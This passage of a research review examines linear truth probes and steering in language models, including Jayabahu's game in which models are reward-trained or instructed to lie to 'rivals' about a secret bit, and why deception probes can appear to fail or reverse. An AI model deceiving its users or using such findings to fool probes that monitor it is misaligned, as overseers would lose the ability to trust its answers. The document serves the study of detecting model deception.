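*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the same ambiguity in a simpler setting, where the prescribed false answer is always the opposite of the truth. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with a letter, and the prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1 on every trial, so a probe can't find the answer by detecting a particular letter. The table shows two trials that differ only in who is asking, with L standing for 0 and K for 1.

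| | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bit (truth) | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter for the prescribed answer | K | L |

On every ally trial, the prescribed answer is the secret bit, so a probe fitted on ally trials gets the same labels whether the researcher calls them "truth" or "prescribed answer". Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, the complete form of label aliasing.

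Suppose an activation contains a number *t*, which is +1 when the bit is 1 and −1 when it is 0, and a number *a*, which represents the prescribed answer in the same way. A linear probe gives the score *w*₁*t* + *w*₂*a*. On ally trials *a* = *t*, so the score is (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*t*, and any two positive weights sort the trials perfectly. On rival trials *a* = −*t*, so the score is (*w*₁ − *w*₂)*t*. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 sort every rival trial correctly by truth, but swapping them sorts every one incorrectly. Both probes give the same scores on ally trials, so testing on those trials cannot distinguish them.

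Jayabahu also proves that the probe's two AUROCs on rival trials, one scored against the truth and one against the prescribed answer, sum to one. The two labels are identical on ally trials, so fitting the probe to either one there produces the same scores. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so each pair of a bit-1 and a bit-0 trial counts towards the truth AUROC if the bit-1 trial scores higher, and towards the prescribed-answer AUROC if the bit-0 trial does. A tie counts half towards each.

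For example, suppose two rival trials with bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.5, and two with bit 0 score 0.4 and 0.9. The bit-1 trial scores higher in only one of the four pairings (0.5 against 0.4), so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. A truth AUROC far below 0.5 is therefore the same result as a high AUROC for the prescribed answer, and it does not show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

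### Fitting on both kinds of trial

Mixed fitting removes this ambiguity by including rival trials, labelled with the true bit, in the fitting data. Jayabahu compared the two ways of fitting at the final layer, just before the model answers. Some models had learned the game through rewards for the prescribed answers, while others had only been told to deceive rivals. The table gives truth AUROCs on held-out rival trials.

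| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained but gives all rivals one answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
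| Mistral-7B, reward-trained but gives all rivals one answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first row, the ally-fitted probe sorts rival trials almost perfectly by the prescribed answer (AUROC 0.994), though not at every layer. In the deceptive models for which Jayabahu plots each layer, the probe sorts rival trials perfectly by truth at some earlier layer and reverses only later. This agrees with Mallen and colleagues' finding about middle and late layers.

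The last two rows show that aliasing does not always make a probe reverse. Those models gave every rival the same bit regardless of the truth, so about half of their answers were false. On these models, a probe that read only the prescribed answer would have had an AUROC of 0, and one that read only the actual answer would have had 0.5. The observed values of 0.815 and 0.969 are closer to what a truth probe would give.

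The mixed-fit probe is not just the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed, since that reversal would correct errors on rival trials but introduce them on ally trials. An answer of 1 means the bit is 1 for an ally and 0 for a rival, so no weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role can produce the labels used in mixed fitting. But Jayabahu did not keep the mixed-fit probe's AUROCs on held-out ally trials, so the results do not show that one direction works for both roles.

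Jayabahu also notes that the mixed-fit probe had 700 fitting examples and the ally-fitted one only about 350, with no comparison at equal amounts of data. The improvement from 0.006 to 1.000 therefore shows that the bit can be recovered, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. A more serious limit, which Jayabahu also states, is that the prompt contains the secret bit, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the input instead of anything the model worked out. Recovering the bit also doesn't show that the model uses it, since steering with the mixed-fit direction hardly changed the reward-trained Gemma's answers.

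A second version of the game addresses the copying problem by making the model infer the bit, for example from the lengths of two queues and a rule that the bit is 1 if queue P is shorter than queue Q. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed-fit probe could detect a stated bit by layer 4, but for an inferred bit it stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000. The delay suggests that the probe detects a result the model has computed. In a smaller run, the ally-fitted probe fell to 0.374 at layer 40, but the model deceived rivals on only about 55% of those trials. Three attempts to reward-train a model to deceive rivals about an inferred bit failed, so this version has no result to compare with the near-zero score.

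### Fixed and refitted probes

Researchers often fit a new probe for each prompt or model and compare the results. Jayabahu shows that refitting the probe can create differences that would not appear with a single probe. The test used Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights unchanged, and 15 versions of the instruction about rivals, from a mild hint to a strict order to lie. The model answered with the bit itself instead of a letter.

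When Jayabahu refitted the probe on ally trials for each version, its truth AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A probe fitted with one reference version and then kept fixed scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14 versions. The gap was largest on a version where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, so both would have passed the usual check.

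The example with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 suggests how this could happen, since a small change in the fitting data can change which of two equally good solutions the fit selects. How often the model lied does not explain it, because two versions that produced lies on 80.3% and 80.5% of rival trials had refitted AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. The activations also changed with the wording, and from layer 16 onward they changed more on rival trials than on ally trials. A refitted score therefore reflects changes in both the activations and the probe.

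Refitting also limits what Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) can show in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* They told models to judge statements honestly, neutrally or dishonestly, and fitted probes under each instruction to predict the answer the model was supposed to give. The probes worked under all three. But when a model is told to lie, the answer it is supposed to give is the truth label reversed, so a probe that predicts that answer is also a truth probe with its sign reversed. The probes' success shows that true and false statements remain separable under each instruction, but it doesn't show that one direction with one sign works for all three.

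A fixed probe can be a worse measure than a refitted one. In a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, Jayabahu took a mixed-fit direction that worked perfectly in the game with a stated bit and applied it to the game where the model had to infer the bit. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new game reached 1.000, so the direction was not a general truth direction.

### How far the artificial cases carry over

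Mixed fitting can rule out only the rival properties that disagree with truth somewhere in the fitting data. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a case where mixed fitting was not enough. In Gemma 3 27B, a direction fitted on plain factual questions reversed after the user declared an "opposite day" and the conversation included a few false answers. They refitted the direction with opposite-day examples included, then tested it during role-play conversations. In one, the model appeared to describe the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. The direction still sorted general science questions correctly, but it reversed on questions about chakras, which the model now answered wrongly every time. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect.

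In one experiment, however, Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies when the model was supposed to play a dishonest person. A probe fitted on those labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. That is closer to the score near 0 expected if the probe had learned literal truth with the sign reversed than to the score near 1 expected if it had learned whether a statement met the user's expectations.

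These artificial cases are good evidence that a direction can pass every test on honest examples and still follow the prescribed answer, and that a model can give a false answer while its activations still encode the true one. However, they are poor evidence of how often either happens, because few real datasets contain a feature as clean as "Banana" and "Shed", though they may contain many weaker ones. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused the failures of deception probes in earlier studies, which used different labels and tasks.

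The truth may also be easier to find in the quirky models than in a model that learned to deceive in some other way. They start from models with ordinary knowledge, are adjusted fairly lightly, and still answer correctly for Alice. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge a harder case, in which a model never uses a process that tracks truth but gives wrong answers only on questions people can't check. A probe fitted on the questions people can check would then have no honest context to learn from.

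There is some evidence of the same ambiguity in ordinary models. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four instruction-trained models answer mathematics and film questions and then judge their own answers. In all eight comparisons, a difference-of-means direction fitted only on correctness in one subject and tested on the other tended to rank wrong answers that the model confidently endorsed above correct answers that it confidently rejected. Lu kept only questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly across repeated attempts, so the result does not show how common such conflicts are in normal use.

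## Experiments that move activations along the direction

A probe can detect a signal that the model never uses, so researchers test whether a model uses a truth direction by moving activations along it while the model runs and recording how the output changes. These experiments could also show what the middle and far ends of the direction mean, although few were designed to do this.

### Interpolation and extremisation

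Interpolation replaces the activation of a false statement with a point on the straight line between it and the activation of the matching true statement:

*h*(λ) = *h*_false + λ(*h*_true − *h*_false), with λ from 0 to 1.

At λ = 0 the activation is unchanged, at λ = ½ it is halfway between the false and true statements' activations, and at λ = 1 it equals the true statement's activation. Extremisation uses the same formula with λ below 0 or above 1, which moves the activation past that of the false or true statement, respectively.

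Most experiments instead add the same vector to every activation, giving *h* + α*v*, where *v* has length one. This raises the projection score by exactly α. Interpolation raises it by λ times the pair's gap, so the two methods give equal scores when

α = λ *v* · (*h*_true − *h*_false).

Two activations can have equal scores and still differ. In the invented example of the Sun sentences, *v* = (0.8, −0.6, 0), the star sentence is at (0.9, 0.2, −0.4) and the planet sentence is at (0.1, 0.3, −0.4). Their scores differ by 0.70. The table shows the results of moving the planet sentence's activation both ways.

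| λ | α | Interpolated activation | Activation after adding α*v* | Score of both | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | (0.50, 0.25, −0.40) | (0.38, 0.09, −0.40) | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.70 | (0.90, 0.20, −0.40) | (0.66, −0.12, −0.40) | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.40 | (1.70, 0.10, −0.40) | (1.22, −0.54, −0.40) | 1.30 | 0.8 |

Interpolation carries over everything that distinguishes the two sentences, including the difference between a star and a planet, so something other than truth may have changed the output. Adding *v* changes only the activation's position along *v*, but it produces an activation that belongs to no actual sentence, even when the score is typical of true statements.

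### What a middling score means

A score's distance from the middle doesn't necessarily show how confident the model is. People may read it that way because the logistic formula that turns scores into probabilities gives 0.5 in the middle.

The curve gives a probability of 0.5 wherever *v · h* + *b* is zero. This can happen because the model is unsure, because the text has no truth value, or because the constant *b* is wrong. Marks and Tegmark found that many of their datasets did not determine the best value of *b*. They set it to zero and subtracted each dataset's average activation, which puts the 0.5 point at that average. If most statements in a dataset are true, the average lies closer to the true end, and typical true statements get probabilities closer to 0.5 regardless of how sure the model is of them.

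The distance from 0.5 is no easier to interpret. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) points out that only the length of the weight vector sets a linear CCS probe's confidence. Suppose the boundary for the Sun sentences is at a score of 0.25. The star sentence is 0.35 above it and gets a probability of 0.59. If the weights and the constant are ten times as large, the same activation gets 0.97, and the order of the statements stays the same. When a direction perfectly separates the statements used to fit the probe, longer weights always lower the logistic regression loss, so only the penalty on their length limits them.

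A probe is well calibrated if about 70% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are true, and likewise for other probabilities. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* measured calibration for probes that had learned from simple statements and then judged answers to questions. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into ten equal groups and averages the difference between each group's probability and its accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Always giving a probability of 0.5 results in a Brier score of 0.25.

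The best-calibrated probe in these tests was a linear support vector machine. It does not produce probabilities, so the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its scores in a separate step, which probably helped its calibration. Adding example questions to the prompt generally made the probes more accurate, but across the exam and trivia questions it improved calibration only for the support vector machine on trivia. For some probes given a passage or an article, examples raised accuracy but worsened calibration, and the researchers suspect overconfidence is the cause.

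Even if a probe is perfectly calibrated, a middling score does not show that the model is uncertain. Suppose the probe assigns a probability of 0.7 to 100 statements, and 70 of them are true. The model might be 70% sure of each one, or it might be certain about all 100 while the probe misreads some of them. The calibration error is the same in both cases. High scores are ambiguous too, since ordinary probes often classify statements about invented cities with high confidence.

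Schouten and colleagues changed probe scores by editing the text before a statement rather than editing activations directly. Some of their statements described a picture that Llama-2-7b could not see, such as "The children are wet." With no other information, a logistic regression probe gave these statements an average probability of 0.51. The average was 0.50 for school science answers, many of which the model could have known. Centring the activations produces an average near 0.5, so the 0.51 is not good evidence that the probe tracks uncertainty.

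A supporting sentence, such as "four children are playing in water", raised the average score to 0.90, and a contradicting one lowered it to 0.10. But when the prompt labeled the supporting sentence incorrect, the average was still 0.81. The model had no other knowledge of the picture, so the shared subject matter probably accounts for much of the rise. The label had more effect on science questions, where it lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.60. Irrelevant text also moved the scores. For probes fitted without any preceding sentences, a string of random characters often shifted the score about as much as relevant evidence.

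### Pushing false statements toward true

Marks and Tegmark ran the experiments that are the best-known evidence that models use a truth direction. They gave LLaMA-13B a prompt with several labelled claims about Spanish words, followed by a false claim for the model to label TRUE or FALSE. To find where the relevant information was, they replaced activations one at a time with those from the same prompt with a true final claim. Swaps in three places affected the model's answer: the word that differed, the end of the claim, and the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer.

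They then added a vector to the activations at the end of each false claim, in layers 7 to 13. They scaled the vector so that, by the probe's own measure, one addition takes the average false statement to the average true one, which corresponds to λ = 1. If *D* is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, the size of the effect is

(*D* for false claims after the push − *D* for false claims) / (*D* for true claims − *D* for false claims).

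For example, if *D* is −0.6 for false claims and 0.4 for true ones, and adding the vector raises *D* for false claims to 0.2, the effect is 0.8. An effect of 1 means the model labels false claims TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The reverse experiment subtracts the vector from the model's activations on true claims. The vectors in the table came from statements about cities or from non-factual text with likely and unlikely endings, so none came from claims about Spanish.

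| Fitting data and method | LLaMA-13B, false to true | LLaMA-13B, true to false | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | LLaMA-2-13B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Cities, difference of means | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
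| Cities and negations, CCS | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Likely text, logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Likely text, difference of means | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The difference-of-means direction had larger effects than the logistic regression direction throughout, as expected if it points in the direction activations move when truth changes. Adding negated statements to the fitting data also increased the effect. In the strongest case, the model went from labelling true claims TRUE with 77% probability to labelling them FALSE with 92% probability.

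An effect above 1 means that the model rejected the altered true claims more firmly than ordinary false ones. The total push may explain this, because the residual stream is a running sum and a vector added at seven layers can build up. By layer 13, the push may be several times the λ = 1 that the scaling suggests, which would make these experiments closer to extremisation than to interpolation.

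The last two rows are controls for plausible text. The likely-text vector from logistic regression had much smaller effects than the truth vectors, which Marks and Tegmark stress as a result for the likely-text vectors in general. But the likely-text difference of means had effects of about 0.6 to 0.7. In LLaMA-2-13B, its false-to-true effect was 0.68, compared with 0.77 for the difference of means from city statements. A vector can therefore substantially change the model's true-or-false judgments without coming from true and false statements.

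### Pushing toward an answer instead of truth

Measuring success by the words TRUE and FALSE also fails to rule out that a vector simply makes the model more likely to write TRUE. Adding such a vector would make the model label false claims TRUE, and subtracting it would make the model label true claims FALSE, as in Marks and Tegmark's results.

Jayabahu's steering experiments show how this can mislead. They used the game in which a model should lie to rivals about a secret bit. The model, Gemma-2-9B, had only been instructed to lie. Jayabahu added the mixed-fit direction to its activations at layer 32, at strengths from −1.37 to +1.37 times the typical activation length there. On rival trials where the bit was 1, the model told the truth 41.9% of the time without steering, 36.5% at −1.37, 52.4% at +0.69 and 43.1% at +1.37.

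Pushing activations along the direction raised the rate of true answers over all rival trials from 21.1% to a peak of 26.4%. The whole increase came from trials where the bit was 1, because the pushes made the model answer 1 more often on those trials. On trials where the bit was 0, the model always answered 1, so its rate of true answers was 0.0% at every strength and in both directions. The increase therefore doesn't show that the direction controls honesty.

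An invented example shows why results should be split by the value of the bit. A model answers 1 on 40% of trials regardless of the bit, and pushing its activations along the direction raises this to 60%. True answers rise from 40% to 60% when the bit is 1 and fall from 60% to 40% when it is 0. A researcher who tested only trials where the bit is 1 would report a large gain in honesty, although with equal numbers of each trial the overall rate of true answers is 50% before and after.

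Jayabahu saw this pattern in Qwen2.5-14B when the model had to infer the bit. As the push along the ally-fitted direction grew, the share of true answers rose from 52.6% to 68.9% on trials with bit 1 and fell from 18.6% to 11.4% on trials with bit 0. This does not rule out a truth representation. A direction that stores the bit's value would also make the model act as if the bit were 1 on every trial. Pushing with the same sign on every trial can't distinguish between the two explanations.

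The mixed-fit direction tracked truth better than the ally-fitted one, but moving activations along it had a smaller effect. In the instructed Gemma, moving from −0.34 to +0.34 changed the rate on bit-1 trials by 12.5 percentage points with the mixed-fit direction and 45.2 points with the ally-fitted one. Their effects were similar in early layers, where the two directions were nearly the same.

In the reward-trained Gemma, Jayabahu subtracted the part of each activation that lay along the direction, and the model's behaviour did not change. But a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly from what remained, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses the bit. Swapping in whole activations did change the answers, which shows that something at that point in the network affects them, but not which component.

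### Many directions that change the answer

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for vectors by their effects on models' responses instead of fitting them to activations. They asked five Qwen and Gemma models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. They then optimized each vector to make a model answer "Yes" when it was added to the activations for a false statement and "No" when it was removed from the activations for a true one, without much affecting responses to unrelated instructions.

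The researchers searched for up to five perpendicular vectors at once. The vectors define a cone, which contains every combination of them with weights of zero or more, and the researchers tested both the vectors and random combinations of them. They measured the share of truthful answers that became untruthful after they removed the tested direction. With a single direction, the share was at least 98.6% in every model. With five, it was 100% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B and 97.3% in Gemma-2-9B, but only 65.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and 27.1% in Gemma-2-2B.

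In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector of each cone had a cosine of only 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference of means, and the others were perpendicular to it. Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra vectors represent related parts of factual reasoning, such as certainty. They may be right, but a simpler possibility is that some of the vectors mean "answer yes." Such a vector would satisfy the first two training goals without representing truth, and it might satisfy the third as well, because most of the unrelated instructions don't call for a yes or a no.

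Two results complicate that explanation. When their output was unrestricted, the models sometimes answered in another language, with words such as "Sí" and "Nein", so the vectors did not just promote one English token. The vectors could still promote agreement in general. The search also does not work for every concept, since it failed to find a useful cone for the sentiment of film reviews.

Removing a direction can also move activations much further than the distance between true and false statements. Suppose true statements score 10 along a direction and false ones score 9. Removing the direction sets both scores to 0, which moves a true statement ten times that distance. The model may then answer "No" because the activation is so unusual. This is more of a concern for Yu and colleagues' experiment because they removed the directions at every layer and every token.

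### Tests that a bias toward one answer cannot pass

Schouten and colleagues used a better test, in which they moved the activations of one statement and measured another. Their prompts to Llama-2-13b asked a science question, said that relevant facts were correct, and then proposed an answer. For example, one prompt asked when New York has its shortest days and said it was correct that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter. The researchers moved the activations of the facts toward "false" in layers 8 to 14, by the distance between the average true and false activations. They did not move the activations of the proposed answer, but measured its score along the same direction.

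If the model uses the direction in its reasoning, moving activations so that the model treats the facts as doubtful should lower the score of an answer the facts support ("December") and raise the score of one they contradict ("June"). Both changes occurred. A general bias toward "correct" or "incorrect" would have moved both scores the same way, so this result is the clearest evidence that the direction plays some part in the model's reasoning.

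The effect was modest, at most about ten percentage points. In the smaller Llama-2-7b, stating in the prompt that the supporting facts were incorrect lowered the score of a supported answer by about 30 points. The researchers moved the activations at the word "correct" and the full stop after it, so they may have changed how the model represented the prompt's claim about the facts, rather than whether it represented the facts as true.

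Ying and colleagues avoided true–false labels altogether. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions, each with the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Their measure was the change in

log *P*(correct answer) − log *P*(wrong answer).

A tendency to write "true" or "yes" cannot raise this number. They added each direction at layer 15, with a strength of −2.

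Domain-specific directions raised the measure by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05. The direction fitted to work across all domains lowered the measure by 0.07, which multiplies those odds by about 0.93. The improvement from the domain-specific directions came from making wrong answers less likely, while the probability of correct answers barely changed.

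Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be good for monitoring but poor for steering. One possible reason is that it combines several domain-specific directions, and only those affect the output. Another is that it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, since the direction fitted on sycophantic lies did even more harm. The effects are too small to support a strong conclusion, and the comparison tested only one steering strength and one sign. Reversing the sign of a small push should roughly reverse its effect, so the result also depends on having the sign of the general direction right.

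### How strength changes the effect

These studies measure the strength of a push in different units. Marks and Tegmark scaled their vectors by the distance between true and false statements, Jayabahu scaled by the length of a typical activation, and Ying and colleagues used a fixed number. In the instructed Gemma, the typical activation length grew from 83 at layer 8 to 860 at layer 40, so a push of 100 is longer than a typical activation at layer 8 but only about 12% as long at layer 40. Only Marks and Tegmark's scale shows directly whether a push stays within the range between false and true statements, at least for a single layer.

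Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what happens as strength increases, first in a simplified model. It has no layers after the push, and it has learned its training data perfectly. The vector is a difference of means between texts that show a concept and texts that don't. For each possible next word *z*, let *M*(*z*) measure, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the word is after the first kind of text. It follows from their definitions that a push of strength α changes the word's probability from *p*(*z*) to

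*p*(*z*) e^(α*M*(*z*)) / (sum of the same product over all words).

A word gains probability as long as its *M* is above the current probability-weighted average of *M*. The push raises that average because it shifts probability towards words with a high *M*. Most words therefore rise in probability, then fall once the average passes their *M*. Only the words with the highest *M* keep rising.

For example, three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and values of *M* of 0, 1 and 2. At α = 1 the probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, and at α = 3 they are 0.01, 0.13 and 0.86. The second word's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.38, then falls to 0.13. If that word were the correct answer to a question, a moderate push would make the model more accurate and a strong one less accurate, but neither change would show what the model knows.

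This may not be why Jayabahu's curve fell after its peak. That experiment compared only two letters on each trial, and in the simplified model the ratio between two words can only rise or only fall as the push grows. The later layers probably respond differently to very large pushes. Jayabahu attributes the fall to ordinary damage from a strong push.

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure this by cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. For a small push in the simplified model, cross-entropy rises by half of α² times the average variance of *M*, so doubling the strength α roughly quadruples the increase. Tests on eleven language models showed the same U-shaped curve around zero strength, and the same rise and fall in the probabilities of individual words.

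Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, as the push along a vector grows, a real transformer's output approaches a fixed set of probabilities that depends only on the vector and not on the prompt. This happens because a transformer rescales its activation to a standard size before choosing a word. For example, suppose two prompts have the activations (1, 2) and (1, −2). Scaled to length one, they are (0.45, 0.89) and (0.45, −0.89), which are easy to tell apart. Adding 100 to the first number and rescaling gives (0.9998, 0.02) and (0.9998, −0.02), which are nearly identical.

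Moving activations very far along a direction cannot show that a model is extremely confident in a statement, because the statement no longer affects the output. In the experiments, adding vectors for "lying" at a strength of 200 made "absurd", "thieves" and "truth" some of the most likely next words. The models were producing words related to lying rather than giving false answers to a question.

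### Leaving the range of natural activations

Problems can also arise between the two endpoints. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested straight-line interpolation on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the seven possible answers lie roughly in a circle, in calendar order. The researchers moved activations from the average for one day to the average for another in 50 steps.

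Moving activations along the curve made the most likely answer pass through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any one day. A line between opposite points on a circle passes through the centre, which is equally far from every day, so there is no reason to expect the midpoint to represent a day halfway between the two.

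Wurgaft and colleagues did not test truth, which has no agreed set of intermediate steps like the days of the week. But their result gives reason for caution about the midpoint, λ = ½. If statements that the model is unsure about lie off the line between true and false, as statements about invented cities seemed to, interpolating along that line will not reach them. The model could therefore have a state of uncertainty even if its output switched suddenly from "false" to "true", and a confused output at the midpoint would not show that the midpoint represents uncertainty.

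Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that under practical assumptions, steering produces activations that no prompt can produce, with probability 1. The set of possible prompts is countable, so prompts produce only countably many points in a continuous space, and a shifted activation almost never lands exactly on one. Even if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the activations differ again at the next.

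Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering a model successfully does not show that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt. Their theorem is less informative about truth directions, because it requires the steered activation to exactly match one that a prompt produces, and so applies equally to a push too small to change any answer. In practice, it matters how far the steered activation is from natural ones and whether the later layers process it normally.

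A strong push along a truth direction might make a model refuse to answer, but this would have been hard to detect in these experiments because they compared only two options. Marks and Tegmark used TRUE and FALSE, Yu and colleagues used "Yes" and "No", Jayabahu used two letters, and Ying and colleagues used two given answers. A model that was about to decline would still have received a score on the two options. Pushes along other directions do cause refusals, including the directions for unanswerable questions and unknown names, and a strong push along a truth direction could do the same if it overlaps with one of these. The refusal would then be a side effect of the overlap and would not show that the end of the truth direction represents doubt.

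### What a split by known and unknown facts would show

None of these studies reports results across a range of intervention strengths separately for facts the model knows and facts it doesn't. Ying and colleagues came closest, grouping questions by how strongly the model favoured the correct answer before they moved its activations. The effects were minimal in the lowest tenth, where the model favoured the wrong answer. In the highest tenth, domain-specific directions raised this measure by about 0.10.

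Ying and colleagues take this to mean that the directions reinforce knowledge the model already has. But the general direction also had its largest effect in the highest tenth, where it lowered the measure by about 0.11, so the model may just be more sensitive to any shift in its activations when it is confident. Favouring a correct answer over a random wrong one is also a weaker test of knowledge than producing the answer.

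The accounts of a truth direction predict different results for such an experiment. In the table, "conclusions" are answers to later questions that depend on the statement.

| What the direction tracks | Interpolating a known pair | Interpolating an unknown pair | Adding a fixed vector to an unknown statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model holds true | The verdict and the conclusions change | Almost nothing changes | The model treats the statement as learned, and the conclusions change |
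| The answer it is about to give | The verdict changes, but not the conclusions | The verdict changes only if the model leans toward one answer | The verdict changes, but not the conclusions |
| Word association | The verdict changes if one ending is more familiar | The verdict favours the more familiar ending, right or wrong | The model treats the ending as more familiar |
| Whether it recalls the subject | Little changes, because both statements have the same subject | Little changes | The model answers more readily but no more accurately |

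These predictions cover only the part of each change that comes from the direction. Interpolation also moves everything else that differs between the two statements, so a fixed vector gives the cleaner comparison.

Moving activations to the midpoint of a known pair would also be informative. If the midpoint represents uncertainty, the model should say it is unsure or ask for more information. If it only balances the two answers, the model should give each about half the time and sound equally confident in both. If it lies outside the range the later layers can handle, the output should contain unrelated words, as it did for the days of the week.

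The choice of measure would affect the result. Suppose a push multiplies the odds of "true" by e, or about 2.7, for every statement. An unknown fact at 50% rises to 73%, while a known fact at 95% rises only to 98%, so the push seems to work much better on unknown facts when measured in percentage points. Log-odds avoid this error because they rise by 1 in both cases.

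## Checks proposed for deciding what a direction measures

Most experiments on truth directions rule out only one or two alternative explanations of what a direction measures. Researchers have also proposed lists of requirements that a direction should meet before anyone says it measures truth or belief, and statistical controls to check whether a high score is meaningful.

### Four standards for belief

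Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for calling an internal representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the readout is mostly right on statements about which the model should have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein require it because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. The test statements have to be settled facts, which excludes claims such as "humans have free will". But truth, textbooks and common opinion agree on settled facts. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since anyone who controls a model's training data can fill it with falsehoods, but decided that reasonableness is too hard to test. The accuracy standard therefore works badly on topics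 where a model has been trained to assert falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues, for example, trained models to assert that cakes bake at 450°F, and a direction that perfectly followed such a model's beliefs would fail on questions about cakes.

Coherence means the readout roughly obeys logic and probability. If "Paris is in France" scores high, its negation should score low, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should score the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The readout should also work on sentences joined with "and". Testing coherence doesn't require knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to one.

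A probe can be accurate but not coherent, or the reverse. In Levinstein and Herrmann's negation tests, probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%. CCS was almost perfectly consistent but barely better than chance. Coherence alone does not show that a probe measures truth, because many other properties are also coherent, such as being true in some fictional world.

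Uniformity means that one way of decoding works in every domain. A direction whose sign flips between subjects fails this requirement because it would need two ways of decoding. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic. A model with a separate truth feature for every topic might still track truth, but nobody could use those features to read its beliefs on a new topic. Better methods could make a model count as more uniform. For example, if researchers could predict which layer to read for each kind of sentence, one procedure might cover sentences that now seem to need several.

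Use means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output, as one would expect of a belief. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" makes the model recommend the newspaper, that is evidence of use. An accurate direction can fail this test. In Jayabahu's reward-trained Gemma, one direction recovered the secret bit perfectly, but steering with it hardly changed the answers. Use is also the hardest standard to test, because the right change in output depends on the model's task. A deceptive model needs accurate information as much as an honest one does, but uses that information to produce different text.

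One objection to the coherence standard is that human beliefs fail it too. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this and reply that human beliefs are coherent enough for theories of belief to be useful, and that the same should hold for models. They don't say how much coherence is enough. The objection matters more for whether to use the word "belief" than for whether a direction is a good instrument, because a monitor that classified two wordings of the same claim differently would be unreliable even if people are inconsistent too.

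### Five validity criteria

In the latest version of *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad judge directions by five criteria, three of which closely match the standards for belief.

| Criterion | What the direction must do | Closest standard for belief |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Classify new statements from the same dataset correctly | Accuracy |
| Generalisation | Classify statements on other topics or in other wordings correctly | Uniformity |
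| Selectivity | Give no verdict on statements that are neither true nor false for the model | None |
| Manipulation | Change the output predictably when researchers move activations along it | Use |
| Locality | Leave the probabilities of unrelated words mostly unchanged | None |

The list has no check for coherence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad plan to add a logical test of whether a model that classifies two statements as true also classifies the two joined by "and" as true.

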